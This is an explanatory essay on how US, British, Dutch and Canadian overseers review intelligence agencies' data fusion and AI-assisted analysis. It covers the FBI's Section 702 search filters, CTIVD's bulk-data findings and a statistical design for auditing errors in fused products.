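Joining datasets can reveal facts that no single dataset contains. Suppose an agency buys location records for the phones in a city of a million people. The records have no names, but one phone is in a street with 200 residents at night and in an office with 500 staff during working hours. If people's jobs are unrelated to where they live, each resident has a 1 in 2,000 chance of working in that office, so probably only one of them does. With an address register and a staff list, the agency can name the phone's owner and see that she visits a cancer clinic every Tuesday. A judge who reviewed only the address register would have had little reason to worry about it.

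CTIVD, the body that reviews the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services, warned in its *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026) that AI could make large datasets both more useful and more intrusive. More than two dozen American rights groups have made a similar point to Congress. They wrote that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" to compile and analyse Americans' data, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*

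Data from allies create another problem for oversight, which Blanchard and Taddeo include among the main ethical challenges of AI in intelligence analysis. Services usually share reports on condition that the recipient asks before passing them on, so an overseer may not be able to see an ally's original source. Each country's overseer also sees only what its own agencies did. If a Dutch detection goes to an American platform and comes back as an American report, reviewers in either country would struggle to find out that both describe the same observation. CTIVD left sharing with foreign services out of its 2026 review, although it had examined part of that subject in 2019.

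An overseer's right to see an agency's files also may not extend to the files of the company that built the model. The agency may never have received the training data, and the company may treat that data as a trade secret. The overseer can still run test cases, but only if the contract allows it and the company has kept the version of the model that produced the report.

### What each overseer can inspect and order

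| Overseer | What it can inspect | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US congressional intelligence committees | Agencies' activities and budgets, including secret ones | Subpoena witnesses, propose laws and shape budgets | They depend heavily on what agencies tell them |
| US inspectors general | Their own agency's records and staff | Recommend changes | They cannot order changes, and some agency heads can stop a review on security grounds |
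| US surveillance court | Procedures for collecting, handling and searching communications, and reported violations | Order the government to correct its procedures | It usually hears only the government's side |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Counterterrorism programmes | Advise and publish reports | It has lacked a quorum |
| Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Warrants and agencies' use of surveillance powers | Refuse warrants, through judicial commissioners | The main question is whether surveillance is lawful |
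| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament | Agencies' spending, policies and mostly past operations | Recommend changes and publish reports | Ministers can withhold some information |
| Dutch approval body (TIB) | Ministers' permissions for the most intrusive powers | Block a power before a service uses it | It does not follow how the service later uses the data |
| Dutch review body (CTIVD) | The services' records, systems and staff | Recommend changes, and make binding decisions on keeping some datasets | Most of its recommendations are not binding |
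| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) | Everything except Cabinet confidences | Recommend changes | It cannot order agencies to follow its recommendations |

Most of these bodies check whether an agency followed the law, but an agency can act lawfully and still misidentify a ship. The Dutch rules come closest to covering accuracy, because they require the services to process data carefully and label it with its source or reliability.

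The US surveillance court has strong powers over a limited subject. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a separate court order for each target. The court could approve the government's procedures for up to a year or order it to fix them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the court had approved another year of collection in March and continues to supervise it. Congress had still not renewed the law in late November, and existing orders last until 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

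The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is much weaker than its name suggests. It should have five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. In early 2025 President Trump removed two Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. The Democratic chair was already due to leave, so the only remaining member was a Republican, Beth Williams. According to The Record, the board could no longer open or close projects, but its staff could continue work it had already approved.

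A federal judge ruled against the removals in May 2025, but an appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, put that decision on hold about six weeks later in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). Williams was still the board's only listed member in April 2026, when its staff published the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The staff largely praised the programme, and civil liberties groups questioned their findings, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* that the fired members' lawyer was still arguing in November that Congress meant the board to be independent of the president.

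In Britain, a minister and a judicial commissioner must both approve most of the intrusive warrants that intelligence agencies use, including warrants for bulk personal datasets. A 2024 law created a lighter process for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Once a commissioner has approved a category of these datasets, the agency can add individual datasets to it without asking the commissioner again. This saves time on harmless material, but it handles fusion poorly because several datasets that are harmless on their own can identify a person when combined.

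In the Netherlands, the TIB rules on requests before the services use a power, and CTIVD checks what they do during and after its use. The TIB assessed 4,445 requests in 2024, or about 18 every working day, and the number rose again in 2025. At that pace, its members can hardly predict everything that analysts will later combine with the data collected.

### Searches that escaped the count

The FBI's use of Section 702 data shows how software can prevent auditors from examining an activity. The FBI may search the data for an American's name or telephone number only under strict conditions, which its staff often broke for years. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) traces many of the violations to "batch jobs", which run many search terms at once, so one improper setting could produce many unlawful searches.

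Congress tightened the rules in April 2024. A supervisor or lawyer must now approve each search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department must audit every search that the FBI identifies as being for an American. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found far fewer violations over the following year, most of them administrative mistakes such as typing errors. But it said that one year was too short to conclude that the problem was over.

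These audits may have missed a whole category of searches. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts narrow a broad set of results to one American's messages without the required approvals, written reasons and records, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, which relies on reports in Wired and The New York Times. The court reportedly decided that narrowing results to one person's messages was itself a search of that person, and ordered the government to rebuild the filters.

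The FBI had trouble with an earlier tool, its "participants filter". Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre* reports that the Justice Department told the court in February 2025 that the filter had run searches nobody had properly counted. The FBI switched it off the next month and restored it after making changes that the department approved.

A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives a compliance rate of 98.9 percent for searches about Americans. But this rate covers only searches that the FBI identified as being about Americans and the Justice Department reviewed. If the FBI logged 10,000 searches, 110 of which broke the rules, and filters ran another 1,000 without approval or a log entry, the published rate would be 98.9 percent but the true rate would be about 90 percent. An opinion article, Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding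 Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that the filters let the government avoid audits in this way. Outsiders cannot check how many searches were involved because the ruling is secret.

Even Congress's intelligence committees have had trouble getting the ruling published. The Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the Senate committee asked for its release by 15 May. The law required the government to release the ruling or publish a summary by 13 September, but it had done neither by late October, according to IBTimes UK. The Justice Department is reportedly appealing.

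A fusion platform makes this sort of narrowing routine. When a user clicks on a person's name, the screen may show messages, journeys and purchases from several databases, and a language model may make dozens of such lookups to answer one question. Officials must agree which of these lookups count as searches before anyone can audit them. Reaching agreement has been difficult even with older tools. EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) describes an inspector general's finding that FBI and Justice Department lawyers often disagreed over basic definitions, and that poor communication delayed reports to the court.

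### Dutch and Canadian reviews

The Dutch have published more than most countries about how their services manage data for automated analysis. In its 2026 review, the oversight body CTIVD found that the services had acquired bulk datasets under several legal powers with different rules. More and more departments were using these datasets, with nobody in overall charge. Staff sometimes did not recognise a collection as a bulk dataset, so they would not have applied the special safeguards. In several cases, employees could open restricted data after their permission had ended, or without ever having had it.

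CTIVD considered the legal safeguards adequate and saw the main risk in how the services applied them. It noted that the services had begun making improvements during the review. They are building software that will limit an employee's access to the period for which the employee has permission, and they plan to extend their logs. In *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in order* (2026), the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom counts thirteen recommendations and complains that this is not the first time CTIVD has found such problems.

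An earlier CTIVD review, *Filteren uit een ongerichte stroom gegevens*, examined software that selects which messages to keep from a mass of intercepted communications. It lists three risks: the services used definitions inconsistently, some checks on the filter were missing, and it was unclear whether staff always obeyed a rule that in some cases they could store only metadata, such as who contacted whom. These are serious weaknesses in a fusion system because analysts won't notice that a message has been discarded if they never knew it existed. Neither review measured how often the software matched or discarded the wrong record.

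A Canadian review may soon provide more direct evidence. In October 2025 the review agency, NSIRA, told ministers that it would examine how departments define, use and govern AI (*Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, 2025). CJME reports that Canadian agencies have used AI for tasks from translating documents to detecting malicious software. NSIRA does not appear to have published any findings yet. It sends its classified reports to ministers and publishes summaries in an annual report, along with the departments' replies, so the public will probably see only part of what it learns.

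### European exclusions and international texts

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if the user is a private contractor. If a police force uses the same fusion software to investigate burglaries, the Act covers that use, and a company that sells one product for both purposes must comply with the Act. Companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU must keep technical documentation and provide it to the EU's AI Office on request, but the Act gives intelligence overseers no similar right.

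The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defence. Countries may also exempt activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international human rights law and democratic institutions.

The European Convention on Human Rights binds intelligence services in its member countries. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that bulk interception needs independent approval at the start, supervision while it is under way, and independent review afterwards. These safeguards limit intrusion into private life but do not set an acceptable error rate for software that links an intercepted call to a ship.

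International texts on military AI address automation bias among the people who use the software. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2023 political declaration that urges states to train staff to understand what military AI can and can't do and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration as of October 2024. A May 2025 draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons directs states to "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

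The declaration is not legally binding, and the UN text was only provisional. The UN wording is more useful for oversight because it includes detecting automation bias. A country can show that it trained its staff by producing attendance records, but to detect the bias it has to find cases where people accepted wrong answers.

### An audit for errors that users cannot see

A partial model for such an audit exists in the FBI's applications for surveillance warrants, which must have a file of documents supporting each factual claim. Worthy News' *DOJ office finds errors in audit of FBI’s surveillance applications* reports that the Justice Department's inspector general compared 29 applications with these files. In a March 2020 memorandum, the inspector general said that the FBI could not find four of the files and that the other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or poorly supported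 facts. The Justice Department later judged only a handful of the errors important, a judgement that required opening the files.

To do the same for a fused product, an agency would have to keep:

- the original images, intercepts and documents, and every database entry as it stood that day;
- the version and settings of each model, including its thresholds and priors;
- a log of the records that the software retrieved, matched or discarded, with their scores;
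- the prompts, the drafts and any changes that people made.

Suppose the auditors pick a report that names a ship. They first judge the original image and intercept without seeing the software's answer. Then they run the saved model version on the saved inputs to see whether it produces the same match, and compare the saved registry entry with independent shipping records. Using today's registry could hide an error that may have been corrected since.

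Auditors should choose products from those that reached users, and then look for each one in the log. If they chose from the log, they would miss anything missing from it, such as the FBI's filtered searches. Staff reports of their own mistakes can't replace these audits. According to GAO (2026), the FBI relies on such reports to find rule-breaking in assessments, which are inquiries it may open without specific facts pointing to a crime or threat. The FBI has acknowledged that the reports probably undercount violations. Justice Department lawyers also audit a sample at each field office, but only about every four years, and a fusion system could go through several models between audits.

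Testing a chatbot that makes a serious mistake in one report out of 100 took about 300 checks, and the same calculation applies to this audit. If 1 percent of products are wrong, the chance that all *n* products in a random sample are right is 0.99 to the power *n*. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, the auditors need

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1.

They must therefore check 299 products. That number is almost the same whether an agency issues 10,000 products a year or ten million. It depends much more on how rare the errors are, and an error rate of 0.1 percent would require 2,995 checks.

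Measuring the error rate takes a larger sample than finding an error. If the auditors find three errors in 299 products, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent. To estimate a rate of 1 percent to within half a percentage point, they would need about 1,500 products. They should also sample the most dangerous products separately. If 2 percent of products concern targets for attack, a random sample of 299 will contain only about six of them.

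The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, they need 598 products. If the sources are false, as with a convincing decoy, no sample size will reveal the error, because the product will match its sources.

In many cases, nobody knows whether an identification was correct. Suppose the auditors trace 299 identifications, confirm that 200 are right, find that 4 are wrong and cannot settle the other 95. The error rate in the sample is then between 1.3 percent, if all 95 are right, and 33 percent, if all 95 are wrong. Leaving out the unsettled cases would give 2 percent, which may be misleadingly low because the ships that auditors can confirm are likely to be the easy ones, such as those that later docked in a friendly port.

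An agency could narrow that range by collecting fresh evidence on some of the sampled cases, for example by ordering another satellite image or asking a port official to look at the ship. It would have to do this before the ship leaves. A fair test of the software also requires auditors to sample places where it reported nothing.

### Secrecy, speed and cost

Agencies have good reasons to resist a large archive of this kind. It would put secret originals from many sources in one place, where a single spy could steal them. Allies might share less if they thought more people would read their reports. Overseers can reduce the risk by working on the agency's premises and publishing error rates without describing the sources. They can also publish useful criticism without revealing secrets, as CTIVD did in its 2026 review, which had no secret version or annex.

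Privacy law can also make auditing harder. Dutch services may keep bulk datasets obtained through special powers, such as hacking, for 18 months. After that they need a minister's permission for each extra year. An auditor rechecking an old match may therefore find that the service has had to delete the evidence.

Officials also worry about speed. In 2023 the Biden administration opposed the privacy board's proposal to require court approval before officials read Americans' messages in Section 702 data. The journalist Eric Tucker reported the administration's warning that this could delay urgent terrorism and espionage cases. FBI and Justice Department staff told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General they were worried that searches had fallen because colleagues might be missing threats. The inspector general did not analyse the cause of the fall, which could also mean that staff had stopped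 making unnecessary searches.

Auditing reports after delivery avoids most of the delay, but it cannot stop the first mistaken attack, because each report goes out before anyone selects it for checking. A sensible division would be to check target identifications before use and sample less dangerous products afterwards.

Checking 299 products at four hours each would take three auditors only about ten weeks. But even offices with a clear duty to audit can struggle to fill their posts. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI's internal audit office consistently had more than a dozen vacancies, while its staff and Justice Department lawyers were reviewing all the same searches for Americans. If the two offices reviewed different samples, the same number of people could check more searches.

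Storage could cost more than staff, since satellite images are large and a busy platform handles millions of detections. To reduce that cost, the overseer's software could select products at random as the agency creates them, without telling the analysts which ones, and the agency would keep full inputs only for those products. This would also leave less for a spy to steal and less private data to hold past its deadline. But after a disaster such as the Minab strike, the product that led to it would almost certainly be outside the sample, so the agency would also need to keep full inputs for every product that could lead to an attack.
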